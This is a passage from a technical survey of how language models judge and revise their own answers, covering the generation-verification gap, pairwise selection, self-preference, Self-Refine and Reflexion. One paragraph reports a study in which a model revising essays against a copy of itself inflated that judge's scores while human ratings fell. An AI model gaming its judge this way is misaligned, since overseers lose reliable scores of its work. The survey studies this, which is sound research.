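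Its choices were still better than chance. Jain reports that the model recovered 36% of the headroom, the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a single sample. This implies that a single sample was right about 35% of the time. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. In the 2021 Codex experiment, choosing by the model's average log-probability recovered about 17%, though on programming problems.

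Jain also argues that the shortfall grows as models get better at generating answers, but two models are too few to establish a trend. A stronger model from another developer improved the selection by about three problems, and a weaker one worsened it by about two, which is also weak evidence. Majority voting did not solve the problem either.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, give a formal definition of the generation-verification gap. Let f be the model that generates answers, g the model that judges them, and u(x, y) the true quality of answer y to question x, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. J(f) is the average quality of f's answers. The judge gives each answer a score s(x, y), and a function w turns the score into a weight. This produces a reweighted set of answers:

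f*(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(s(x, y))

gap(f, g) = J(f*) − J(f)

In the simplest case, w is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, so the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. *Mind the Gap* illustrates this with a problem about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. Three of five sampled answers give the correct $10, one gives $6 and one gives $8. The judge accepts two of the $10 answers and the $8 one, which raises accuracy from 60% to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the 40 points between the original accuracy and 100%, which gives about 17%.

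The gap follows directly from the two error rates. If a share a of the answers to a question are right, and the judge has a false acceptance rate A and a false rejection rate R on them, then the accuracy after filtering is

a(1 − R) / [a(1 − R) + (1 − a)A]

The answers a judge accepts are more likely to be correct than the model's answers overall whenever the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Both acceptance rates have to be measured on answers to the same question. A model that only recognises hard questions can have good error rates across a whole test, but this doesn't help it choose between two answers to one question.

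Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families before any instruction training, using 128 answers per question. Some small models, such as Llama-2 7B, had a gap of zero or less on mathematics with nearly every method of judging. When models reasoned before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew with training compute, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. A strong model makes fewer mistakes for a judge to catch, and they are likely to be subtler. Within a model family, the gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger generator.

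A larger generation-verification gap in this sense is better, because it measures the improvement over a single sample when the judge chooses among several. Jain's "cliff" is the further improvement that perfect choices would bring. For GPT-5.4-mini, the gap was about 7 percentage points and the cliff about 13, so a model can have a positive gap and still choose badly.

### Comparing answers in pairs

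Models choose better among their own answers when they compare them directly. The usual alternative is pointwise scoring, in which the model rates each answer separately and a program keeps the highest-rated one. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that these ratings often bunch at the top of the scale. On one programming problem, where 4 of 16 solutions were right, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 12 of the 16 the maximum score of 10. The selected solution passed the examples but was too slow for large inputs. On another problem, the only right solution got 8 and a wrong one got 10.

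V1's inference method shows the model two of its answers at once and asks it to rate each from 1 to 10. Comparing every pair of 16 answers would take 120 calls, so the method limits itself to a fixed number. It first compares each answer with a minimum number of others. Then, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, it repeatedly ranks the answers and pairs those with similar scores that have not yet been compared. These comparisons are the most useful because the ranking is least certain between answers with similar scores.

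The score of answer i is its weighted win rate, summed over its opponents j:

score(i) = Σ w(i, j) · v(i, j) / Σ w(i, j)

w(i, j) = max(|r(i) − r(j)| / 9, τ)

Here v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, r is the rating in that comparison, and τ is a small minimum weight so that near-ties still count. Suppose an answer beats one opponent by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 6 to 7. The weights are 6/9 and 1/9 (if τ is at most 1/9), so the answer scores 0.86, compared with an ordinary win rate of 0.5.

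Models judged solutions to programming problems more accurately when they compared them in pairs than when they scored each one separately. With 16 solutions per problem, comparing pairs raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on the CodeContests problem set from 66.1% to 73.3%. When both methods were given 64 calls for generating and judging solutions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on programming problems with pairs and about 33% with separate scores.

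Singh and colleagues also tried the method on SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real issues from Python projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each issue and chose among them without running any code. Taking the first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues, while choosing by pointwise scoring resolved 28.3% and choosing by pairwise comparison resolved 33.3%. A later conference version of *V1* adds tests on agents working in a Linux terminal and on open-ended medical questions.

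Comparing two answers helps partly because the model rates both on the same scale in one call, whereas a rating of 8 may mean something different in separate calls. Comparison also draws the model's attention to where the answers differ. If two answers to a mathematics problem disagree, at least one is wrong, and the point where their reasoning diverges is a good place to look for the mistake. On the programming problem with the slow solution, comparison highlighted that one solution checked every group against every element while the other looked up divisors.

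Pairwise comparison helps less when most samples are already right. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) had models judge their own candidates on several separate aspects and found that this worked best on harder tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. Self-consistency remained competitive on AIME, where accuracy was already high. A tournament also picks a winner when every candidate is wrong, so it cannot replace a judgment of whether to accept the answer.

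### Errors in a model's own text

When there is only one answer to judge, its position in the conversation can affect whether the model corrects it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The 14 open-weight models were not using extended reasoning, and the prompt did not ask them to look for errors. The test had 286 trivial questions with answers such as "1 + 1 is 3", 1,313 grade-school word problems with a planted mistake in the reasoning, and 448 harder problems with wrong solutions that another model had written. Tsui defines the blind spot as

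1 − P(correct result | error in own reply) / P(correct result | error in user's message)

The measure is 0 if a model corrects an error equally often whether it appears in the model's own answer or comes from the user, and 1 if the model corrects the error only when it comes from the user. The average was 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced that average by 89.3%. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer.

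| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Own reply plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models usually had the knowledge to correct these errors, since they did so when the error came from the user. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. In ordinary instruction datasets, only 5–10% of responses contain a correction marker such as "Wait" or "However" at the start of a sentence. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median response contains 30 such markers in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. Qwen3-14B averaged 12% accuracy with its thinking mode off and 84% with it on. Adding "Wait" with thinking mode off raised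 its accuracy to 88%.

But the models had not made these mistakes themselves. A model that makes an error because it misunderstands the subject may miss that error wherever it appears. Some models returned an empty reply after a planted error, which Tsui counted as a failure, so part of the blind spot may be a tendency to stop after a finished answer. Because every item contains an error, the benchmark doesn't show how often adding "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

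*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports more favourable results. All the models tested could recover after their reasoning was altered, including some with no advertised training in self-correction. On a set of competition problems, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B recovered about as well as QwQ, an early reasoning model. Both studies suggest that models can correct themselves without special training, but their findings differ on how often models do so unprompted.

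A model may also overrate its own work, a tendency known as self-preference. Higher ratings for its own answers don't prove this, because those answers may be better. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), studies that control for quality find smaller effects. One concluded that strong judges' self-preference on tasks with checkable answers was mostly warranted, because their answers were right. Another gave 20 judges pairs of equally good texts and found that eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, after similar controls.

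Other recent studies still find self-preference. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, compares each judge's preference for a related model with human labels and with the preferences of six control judges. Most pairs of judge and related model showed the bias. One explanation is that judges prefer familiar text, meaning text they assign a high probability. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were equally familiar to the judge and still found the bias. Among the most familiar outputs, the bias measured 1.48 on programming tasks and 1.03 on medical ones, where 1 means no preference. Self-preference therefore seems to depend heavily on the judge and the task.

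The effect of a model's bias toward its own style also depends on how its judgments are used. In a method like V1, all the candidates come from the same model, so a general bias toward that model's style largely cancels out. When a model decides whether its own answer is good enough to accept, the same bias leads it to accept wrong answers.

This bias can grow with repeated revision. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) studied a loop in which a model critiques and rewrites its draft, keeping the new version only if the model rates it higher than the old one. The paper measured self-bias by how much the model overrated its drafts on average and how skewed its rating errors were, and reports that the loop amplified this bias. Selection alone would have this effect, because keeping the highest-rated draft favours drafts the model has overrated, even if its rating errors are random.

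### Finding an error and fixing it

To revise part of an answer, a model has to know where the mistake is. In 2023 Tyen and colleagues tested finding mistakes and fixing them separately. Models of that time were poor at locating mistakes in their own reasoning but could correct them when told the location. Samanta and colleagues point out that the second result is not surprising, because continuing from a correct beginning takes the same abilities as solving the problem.

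Samanta and colleagues suspected that mistakes are hard to locate in ordinary chains of thought because the steps have no clear boundaries. They had the model write one step at a time and end each with a marker. If the verdict was "incorrect", the model read the numbered steps and named the first wrong one. A program then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from what was left.

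To check the locations, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini identify the first mistake in each solution, and took the earliest one named when the three models disagreed. By this standard, the remaining text was free of mistakes in 60–80% of cases with separate steps and in 30–45% with an ordinary chain of thought. The standard is imperfect, since the three models agreed exactly only 51% of the time. A model could also score well by always choosing the first step, but the larger models didn't do this, and their choices clustered around the reference step.

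Models reached the right answer two to four times as often when they continued from a mistake-free beginning as when they continued from a flawed one. Some of that difference may arise because models are better at both finding mistakes and solving the rest on easier problems. When an oracle label identified the wrong answers, the complete method improved accuracy by 20–40% over ordinary chain of thought.

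Without the oracle label, the outcome depended on how the loop ended. When the model accepted an answer, revision had broken 2.5% of the right answers and fixed 6.4% of the wrong ones. When the verdict was "incorrect" but the model couldn't find a wrong step, revision had broken 51.3% of the right answers. When the loop ran out of rounds, it had broken 77.4%. Failure to find a mistake was therefore often a sign that the verdict was wrong, so the researchers changed the method to restore the original answer in the last two cases. This made the overall effect positive at nearly every round. Samanta and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the method works by genuine self-correction or structured resampling.

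### Whether re-reading can add information

Some people argue that self-evaluation can't work even in principle because re-reading an answer provides no new information. The argument rests on the data processing inequality. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If a process produces Z using only Y and random numbers unrelated to X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

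A model produces its draft, critique and revision from the question, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the random draws of sampling. Together, these texts can't contain more information about the right answer than the question and the weights already did.

The inequality is correct, but it often sets no useful limit. The clauses of a SAT puzzle already determine which solutions work, and most mathematics problems likewise determine their answers. The solver lacks computation, and the inequality doesn't limit what more computation can achieve. A model that rechecks its algebra may find a mistake without using any information beyond what the question already implies.

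Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, raise the same objection and answer that self-improvement extracts "hidden knowledge" that is hard to reach. A model can easily compute the probability of a complete response it is given, but finding its most probable response can be computationally intractable. They sampled 50 responses per question and kept the most probable one, which was often more accurate than taking the most likely token at each step. But the same rule failed on programs written by Codex.

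*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures the information that an observer with limited computing power can use, a quantity that computation can increase. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pseudorandom number generator. A short seed determines its entire output, but a good generator's output looks random to an observer who has limited computing power and doesn't know the seed. An increase in usable information is consistent with the data processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing can make existing information more usable without creating any.

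Re-reading an answer can't reveal the correct one when neither the question nor the model's weights determine it. For example, a model that never learned the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid can't find it out by re-reading its answer.

Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, a preprint without peer review, makes a narrower argument about shared blind spots. Let G be the model's answer, T whether it is right, S the model's score for it, and Z a variable for the kinds of problem on which the model both makes mistakes and misses them. Brilliant assumes that once G and Z are known, S says nothing more about T. It follows that

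I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

In words, the score can add no more information about correctness than knowing the blind spots would. This bound depends mostly on the assumption, which rules out a judge that learns something by working through the question again. Brilliant acknowledges this and notes two further limits. Since nobody observes Z directly, one could define it so broadly that the bound is always true but uninformative. Even with a well-defined Z, the right-hand side could be large.

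The argument is more useful as a warning against treating repeated verdicts as independent evidence. If nine verdicts on an answer were independent, and each had the single-verdict error rates that Samanta and colleagues measured, a majority vote would have a false acceptance rate of roughly 12% and a false rejection rate of roughly 14%. The rates they measured for the majority vote were 29.8% and 30.1%, hardly better than those of one verdict, which suggests that a model asked nine times mostly repeats the same mistakes.

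## Self-Refine: a model critiques and rewrites its own draft

A critique can help improve a reply in a conversation, even though there is no single right answer to check the reply against. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea with a loop in which one model writes a draft, critiques it and rewrites it, with no extra training.

Self-Refine greatly improved GPT-4's scores on writing tasks but barely changed its math scores. At least one of the large gains came from a weak first prompt. Models from 2025 gain little when they revise difficult work without help.

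### The algorithm

Self-Refine uses three prompts with the same model M, and each prompt contains a few worked examples. The examples in the drafting prompt pair an input with an output. Those in the critique prompt add a critique, and those in the revision prompt also add an improved output. If x is the task, y a draft and c a critique, the steps are

y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)

cₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ c₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ cₜ)

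The sign ‖ means the program joins the texts into one prompt. The revision prompt includes every earlier draft and critique so the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the critique contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds. The program normally returned the last version, but for the acronym and dialogue tasks it returned the version the model itself had scored highest. For dialogue, it excluded the first draft from this choice.

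In one example, the first draft is a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The model's critique is that the code is slow because it uses brute force, and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better. The revised function returns (n*(n+1))//2. For n = 1,000,000, this replaces about a million additions with one addition, one multiplication and one division. The critique is specific because it identifies what makes the code slow, and actionable because it supplies the formula. The first draft was already correct, so the model only had to find a faster method.

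### Results on seven tasks

The table gives GPT-4's results in percent.

| Task | Score | First draft | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sentiment of a review | Comparisons won, with a model as judge | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Reply in a conversation | Comparisons won, with a model as judge | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Invent an acronym for a title | Comparisons won, with a model as judge | 30.4 | 56.0 |
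| Write a sentence with 20–30 given concepts | Coverage of the concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Make a program faster | Programs optimised | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Make a program easier to read | Variables with suitable names, according to GPT-4 | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Solve grade-school word problems | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

These scores measure different things. The two dialogue figures come from comparing drafts directly with revisions and add up to 100, so drafts and revisions of equal quality would score 50 each. The 49.2-point difference is the winning margin in that comparison, while the 0.2 points in mathematics are a change in accuracy. The paper's headline average gain of about 20 points mixes the two kinds of measurement. The readability task starts from an existing program rather than a first draft by the model.

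GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT improved on the same six tasks, but only three of GPT-3.5's gains and four of ChatGPT's were statistically significant, compared with all six of GPT-4's. Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model, couldn't carry out the critique-and-rewrite loop. It often repeated its draft or invented a conversation instead of revising, even when the researchers supplied the critique.

### Why mathematics did not improve

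ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of the mathematics problems, but its first answers were wrong on 25.2% of all problems. Even if every critique that found a fault was of a wrong answer, the critiques must have missed at least 76% of the wrong answers. Missing words are easier to spot than mathematical errors because the model can compare the sentence with the list of required words, and a dull reply can nearly always be made livelier.

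Madaan and colleagues also ran the loop with an oracle label that identified wrong answers, so that the model revised only those. They report gains above 5% in their text, but their table shows smaller ones. GPT-3.5 rose from 64.1% to 68.9%, ChatGPT from 74.8% to 76.2%, and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.8%. Since right answers were left unchanged, these gains imply that the models corrected only 6% to 13% of their wrong answers. The external verdict therefore solved only part of the problem, because the models still had to work out what was wrong.

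The researchers' own analysis of 35 failures in mathematics and code optimisation supports this. The critique put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model failed to carry out a good critique in only 6%.

### Specific critiques and repeated rounds

Madaan and colleagues tested how much the critique contributes by replacing it with a generic one, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", or by having the model revise without one.

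| Task | Specific critique | Generic critique | No critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation (ChatGPT) | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Sentiment reversal (ChatGPT) | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronyms (GPT-3.5) | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

The order is the same each time, but only the differences in sentiment reversal are clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty, which is about 3.5 points either way for code and 8 for acronyms.

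*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), which trained a critic for generated web pages, gives a more recent example of a specific critique. The critic found that a voting page showed the results too early and that a missing identifier blocked new votes. Fixing these faults turned two failed checks into passes.

Averaged over the three models, the code score rose most in the first round, from 22.0 to 27.0, and then reached 27.9 and 28.8. Constrained generation, the task with the list of concepts, went from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7. Sentiment reversal improved slowly and fairly evenly, from 33.9 to 36.8 over three rounds. Acronyms could get worse between versions, and one went from 11 points out of 25 to 17, 12 and 17.

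To check whether the benefit came only from having more attempts, Madaan and colleagues compared ChatGPT's refined output with four separate first drafts. Human judges still preferred the refined output to all four. This control doesn't show how Self-Refine would compare with a good verifier choosing among the same number of samples.

### Objections to the gains

Three of the seven results depend on which of two texts a model preferred. The judge was GPT-4 according to the paper, but GPT-3.5 for dialogue according to its appendix on that task. Self-preference may therefore have inflated the scores. Madaan and colleagues respond that GPT-4's choices correlated with human ones, at 68% to 82% depending on the task. They also report blind human comparisons, in which GPT-4's refined replies won 54% of the time, lost 16% and tied 30%. This supports a gain in dialogue, though a smaller one than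 the 74.6% suggests. According to the appendix on human evaluation, the paper's authors did the judging themselves, which is a weakness even in a blind test.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model's own scores guide revision. GPT-3.5 edited college application essays for five rounds while a second copy of GPT-3.5 critiqued and scored them. The copy's scores rose well above those of human annotators, whose ratings fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The effect was weaker with GPT-4.

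A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the editing history, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the editor and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Self-Refine used a fresh judge for its final comparisons, but it chose the best acronym or reply using scores from inside the loop, which is riskier. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) avoids the problem by having a program check the revised answers, on the grounds that a flawed judge can't fairly grade revisions written to satisfy it.

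The objection with the clearest experimental support is that the first prompt was unclear. Huang and colleagues, who introduced the term intrinsic self-correction, noticed that the drafting prompt for constrained generation had no clear instruction to use all the concepts, but the critique prompt included a question about which ones were missing. The revision could therefore improve simply because the model now had the full instructions.

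They repeated the experiment with a 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, then added a sentence to the first prompt that asked for a paragraph including "ALL" of the concepts.

| Version | First draft (1 call) | After self-correction (7 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Published result for ChatGPT | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Repeat with the original prompts | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| Repeat with the fuller first prompt | 81.8 | 75.1 |

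In the retest, one call with complete instructions did better than seven calls with the original instructions, and applying self-correction to that call's output made it worse. Given these results, there is no longer a reason to use Self-Refine for this task.

The dialogue result may have a similar problem. Its drafting prompt lists ten desired traits, but it describes "interesting" as "The response is not interesting" and "engaging" as not very engaging. One of its example replies is "That's just the way it is." Madaan and colleagues found that the refined replies were more engaging and interesting than the first drafts, the same two traits that the prompt misdescribed. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a corrected prompt, so it is unknown how much these errors affected the result.

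Code optimisation is the strongest positive result. The first prompt already asked for a faster program, and the score didn't depend on a judge's preferences. GPT-4 gained 8.7 points on this task. Huang and colleagues also accept that self-correction may help with style and safety, where models can assess their own responses more reliably than they can assess reasoning.

### Refinement with newer models

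*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest later test. It gave 34 models 1,000 problems, including university essay questions, law questions from the California bar exam, and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. In one condition, the models revised without help for up to five turns, counting the first answer. In another, they were told after each turn which criteria they had missed.

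| Model | First answer | Turn 5, no help | Turn 5, told what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |

No model gained more than 2.6 points without help, except in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. The all-or-nothing score doesn't count partial improvement, so an answer that goes from meeting six criteria to meeting nine still fails. But the models clearly had room to improve, and they usually stopped around the third or fourth turn.

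Reasoning models may gain little from a separate revision because they already do much of their checking before the first answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after the first turn and used phrases associated with checking and correction much less often.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the whole checklist before revising, without learning which criteria it had missed, it reached 75.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can revise but struggle to identify what needs revising. The experiment doesn't fully separate these abilities, because many checklists came from reference answers and may reveal part of the solution. The model also wrote its first answer without the checklist, and as in constrained generation, the same information might have worked just as well in the first prompt.

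Even detailed feedback doesn't guarantee a successful revision. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under constraints, a program told models exactly which rules they had broken. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its errors, and every other model corrected less than 60%.

Vague requests to improve a draft can make it worse over many rounds. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4, in 12-turn loops. On programming problems, the stronger models did best on the first turn, and their pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. But each model saw only its previous output, not the original task, so this result is weak evidence about Self-Refine, which repeats the task every time. The results on scientific ideas are more relevant. Asking for novelty made ideas more original at first but less feasible later. When asked for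 practicality, Claude received nearly perfect feasibility scores from the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by the eighth turn.

A method that can reject its own revision has produced more favourable results. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first test candidate verifiers on pairs of answers in which one has a planted fault, such as an unsupported claim. They keep the verifier whose lowest score across the kinds of fault is highest. This verifier identifies one weakness in a draft, the model repairs it, and the program returns the repaired version only if the verifier scores it higher than the draft.

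The benefit of this last choice depends on how often the draft and the revision differ in adequacy (q) and how often the verifier then picks the better one (p). Compared with tossing a coin, it raises the share of adequate answers by

q(p − 1/2)

If the two versions differ in 20% of cases and the verifier is right in 80% of those, the gain is 6 percentage points. Across six open-ended benchmarks, the method's answers beat direct answers in 59.0% of comparisons for the small model Qwen3-8B and 57.2% for the newer Qwen3.8-27B, where 50% would mean no difference. The gain is modest and doesn't come purely from self-critique, because answers from a larger model helped define the verifier's criteria.

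Human experts' judgments give weaker support for refinement. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), when specialists chose a critique-refined answer as the best, they said it needed no further work 52% of the time, compared with 42% when they chose an original answer. The difference was not statistically significant. The study recommends refining only answers estimated to be too poor to use.

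That advice requires a good stopping rule, but many systems still use a fixed number of rounds. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) points out that a fixed limit can't detect when several rounds have produced essentially the same text. Letting the model decide gives very different results from one model to another. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), where models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 71.6% of its drafts and GPT-4o rejected 3.6%.

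## Reflexion: written lessons from failed attempts

Self-Refine works when there is a draft to edit. An agent that has spent thirty steps searching the wrong drawers has to start again, ideally with something learned from the failed attempt. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model write a short lesson after each failure and put that lesson in the prompt for the next try.

Reflexion raised scores on most of the tasks tested. But most of the experiments relied on something other than the model's own judgment to determine whether an attempt had failed. Developers have since built similar memories into agents that run for much longer, with mixed results.

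### The algorithm

Reflexion has an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that writes the lesson. The actor and the self-reflection model are prompted language models. The evaluator can be a language model, a program or an answer key. If x is the task and mₜ the lessons stored before attempt t, the steps are

τₜ = M_actor(x, mₜ)

rₜ = M_eval(τₜ)

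sₜ = M_reflect(τₜ, rₜ, mₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = the most recent Ω lessons in mₜ and sₜ

Here τ is the full record of the attempt, r is its score (often just pass or fail), and s is the new lesson. Shinn and colleagues set Ω between 1 and 3 because models in 2023 could process only short prompts. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the tries run out.

The model's weights never change, so the model learns from one attempt to the next only through its written lessons. A bare "fail" after thirty actions doesn't identify the action that caused the failure, so the lesson is the model's guess about the cause.

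In one example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it searched the drawers and then picked up a mug from desk 1, which also held a lamp. It then tried to go to desk 1 to look for a lamp, although it was already there, and the simulator returned "Nothing happens." It moved on to desk 2, which had no lamp, wrote that it had found one, and tried twice to switch it on.

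Afterwards, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded.

The diagnosis was wrong, or at least irrelevant. The successful attempt took the mug first, which is the order the lesson gave as the cause of the failure. The real mistake was leaving the desk that had the lamp. The lesson probably helped because it recorded where the lamp was, so a lesson can be useful even if its explanation of the failure is wrong.

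### Where the verdict came from

| Task | What decided that an attempt had failed | Origin of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, first version | A hand-written rule: the same action and response more than three times in a row, or more than 30 actions | External |
| ALFWorld, second version | A language model's classification of the attempt | Self-evaluation |
| HotpotQA, questions about Wikipedia articles | An exact match with the right answer | External (an oracle label) |
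| Programming | Tests that the model wrote and a computer ran | Mixed |

The ALFWorld simulator signals when a task is complete, but not when an attempt has failed. The hand-written rule detects failures by checking whether the agent is stuck or wandering.

Shinn and colleagues write that the HotpotQA agent corrected its mistakes without access to the right answer. Its prompt didn't include the right answer, but the verdict it received came from comparing its answer with the right one. Even a verdict of just "wrong" can be informative. For example, if the agent has answered "yes" to a yes-or-no question, it can infer that the right answer is "no".

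For the programming tasks, the model wrote a varied set of tests along with their expected results, as in the odd-elements example. A program discarded any tests with invalid syntax, and the loop used at most six of the rest. The benchmark's hidden tests scored only the final submission.

Reflexion is therefore only partly self-evaluation. The model always writes the critique, but in most of these experiments the judgment of whether an attempt succeeded comes at least partly from outside the model.

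### Results

On ALFWorld, the agent ran on GPT-3 and, using the hand-written rule, solved 130 of 134 tasks over repeated attempts. The baseline, ReAct, alternates written thoughts with actions. It also retried after failures, but without lessons, and stopped improving after six or seven attempts. Reflexion finished 22 percentage points ahead. Because both agents could retry, the extra attempts alone don't explain this gain.

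The other results in the table are percentages for GPT-4. HumanEval is the problem set OpenAI wrote to test Codex, and MBPP is another set of short programming problems.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| 40 hard Leetcode problems, Python | 7.5 | 15.0 |
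| HotpotQA, with the relevant text supplied | 68 | 80 |
| HotpotQA, with the agent searching Wikipedia | 39 | 51 |

The programming baseline is a single attempt at each problem, so some of those gains may come from having tests and several tries. The doubled Leetcode score means six problems solved instead of three.

The HotpotQA experiments give more evidence about the lessons themselves. Baseline agents that simply retried didn't solve any of the questions they had got wrong the first time. In a separate comparison, Shinn and colleagues gave the agent the record of its latest attempt. Adding a written lesson improved accuracy by another 8 percentage points, or 8 of the 100 questions.

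Reflexion didn't help on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts at 100 requests because the agent wasn't improving and its lessons weren't useful. They suggest that the task needs more varied exploration than the method produces. Reflexion also made no difference to starchat-beta, a weaker open model, which scored 26% on HumanEval with and without it.

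### Why the MBPP score fell

Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop on MBPP Python to false acceptance. Of the MBPP programs that passed the model's own tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Once a wrong program passes, the loop ends and the agent submits it.

These percentages are shares of the accepted programs, whereas a false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. The paper also reports that 59% of the programs that failed the model's tests on MBPP were right, as were 40% on HumanEval. If all these figures describe the submitted programs, the tests accepted about half of the wrong programs on MBPP and about one in seven on HumanEval.

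False acceptance explains why Reflexion gained so little on MBPP, but it can't by itself explain a score below the baseline. A wrong first draft that passes its tests counts as a failure with or without Reflexion. For the score to fall (other than by chance), the loop has to turn correct programs into wrong ones, which can start with a false rejection. Suppose the model writes a correct odd-elements function, but its test wrongly expects 8 from the list 2, 4, 6. The function fails, the model writes a lesson about including even numbers, and the revised function passes. This would count in the paper's figures as a wrong program that passed its tests, although the error began when the test rejected a correct one.

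Shinn and colleagues consider false rejections the lesser problem, because the model may identify the test as wrong and keep its program. On MBPP it would have needed to do this often, since most of the programs that failed their tests were correct.

### Removing the tests or the lessons

To separate the effects of the tests and the lessons, Shinn and colleagues removed each in turn on the 50 hard Rust problems.

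| Self-written tests | Written lessons | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30 (60%) |
| No | Yes | 26 (52%) |
| Yes | No | 30 (60%) |
| Yes | Yes | 34 (68%) |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell whether its program was right, so it had to revise in every round and made harmful edits. With tests but no lessons, the agent learned that something was wrong, but its fixes didn't address the errors the tests and compiler found.

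Each problem is worth 2 percentage points here, so the full method solved only four more problems than the baseline. Even if it solved those four and every problem the baseline had solved, four coin flips would all land the same way one time in eight. The eight-problem difference between lessons with tests and lessons without them is harder to attribute to chance. On the same generous assumption, the comparison is with eight coin flips, which would all land the same way one time in 128.

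The experiment therefore reasonably supports the claim that lessons need tests, but only weakly supports the claim that adding lessons to tests helps. Removing the tests also removed the stopping rule, so the model had several chances to break a correct program. The 52% may be due more to those forced revisions than to any fault in the lessons.

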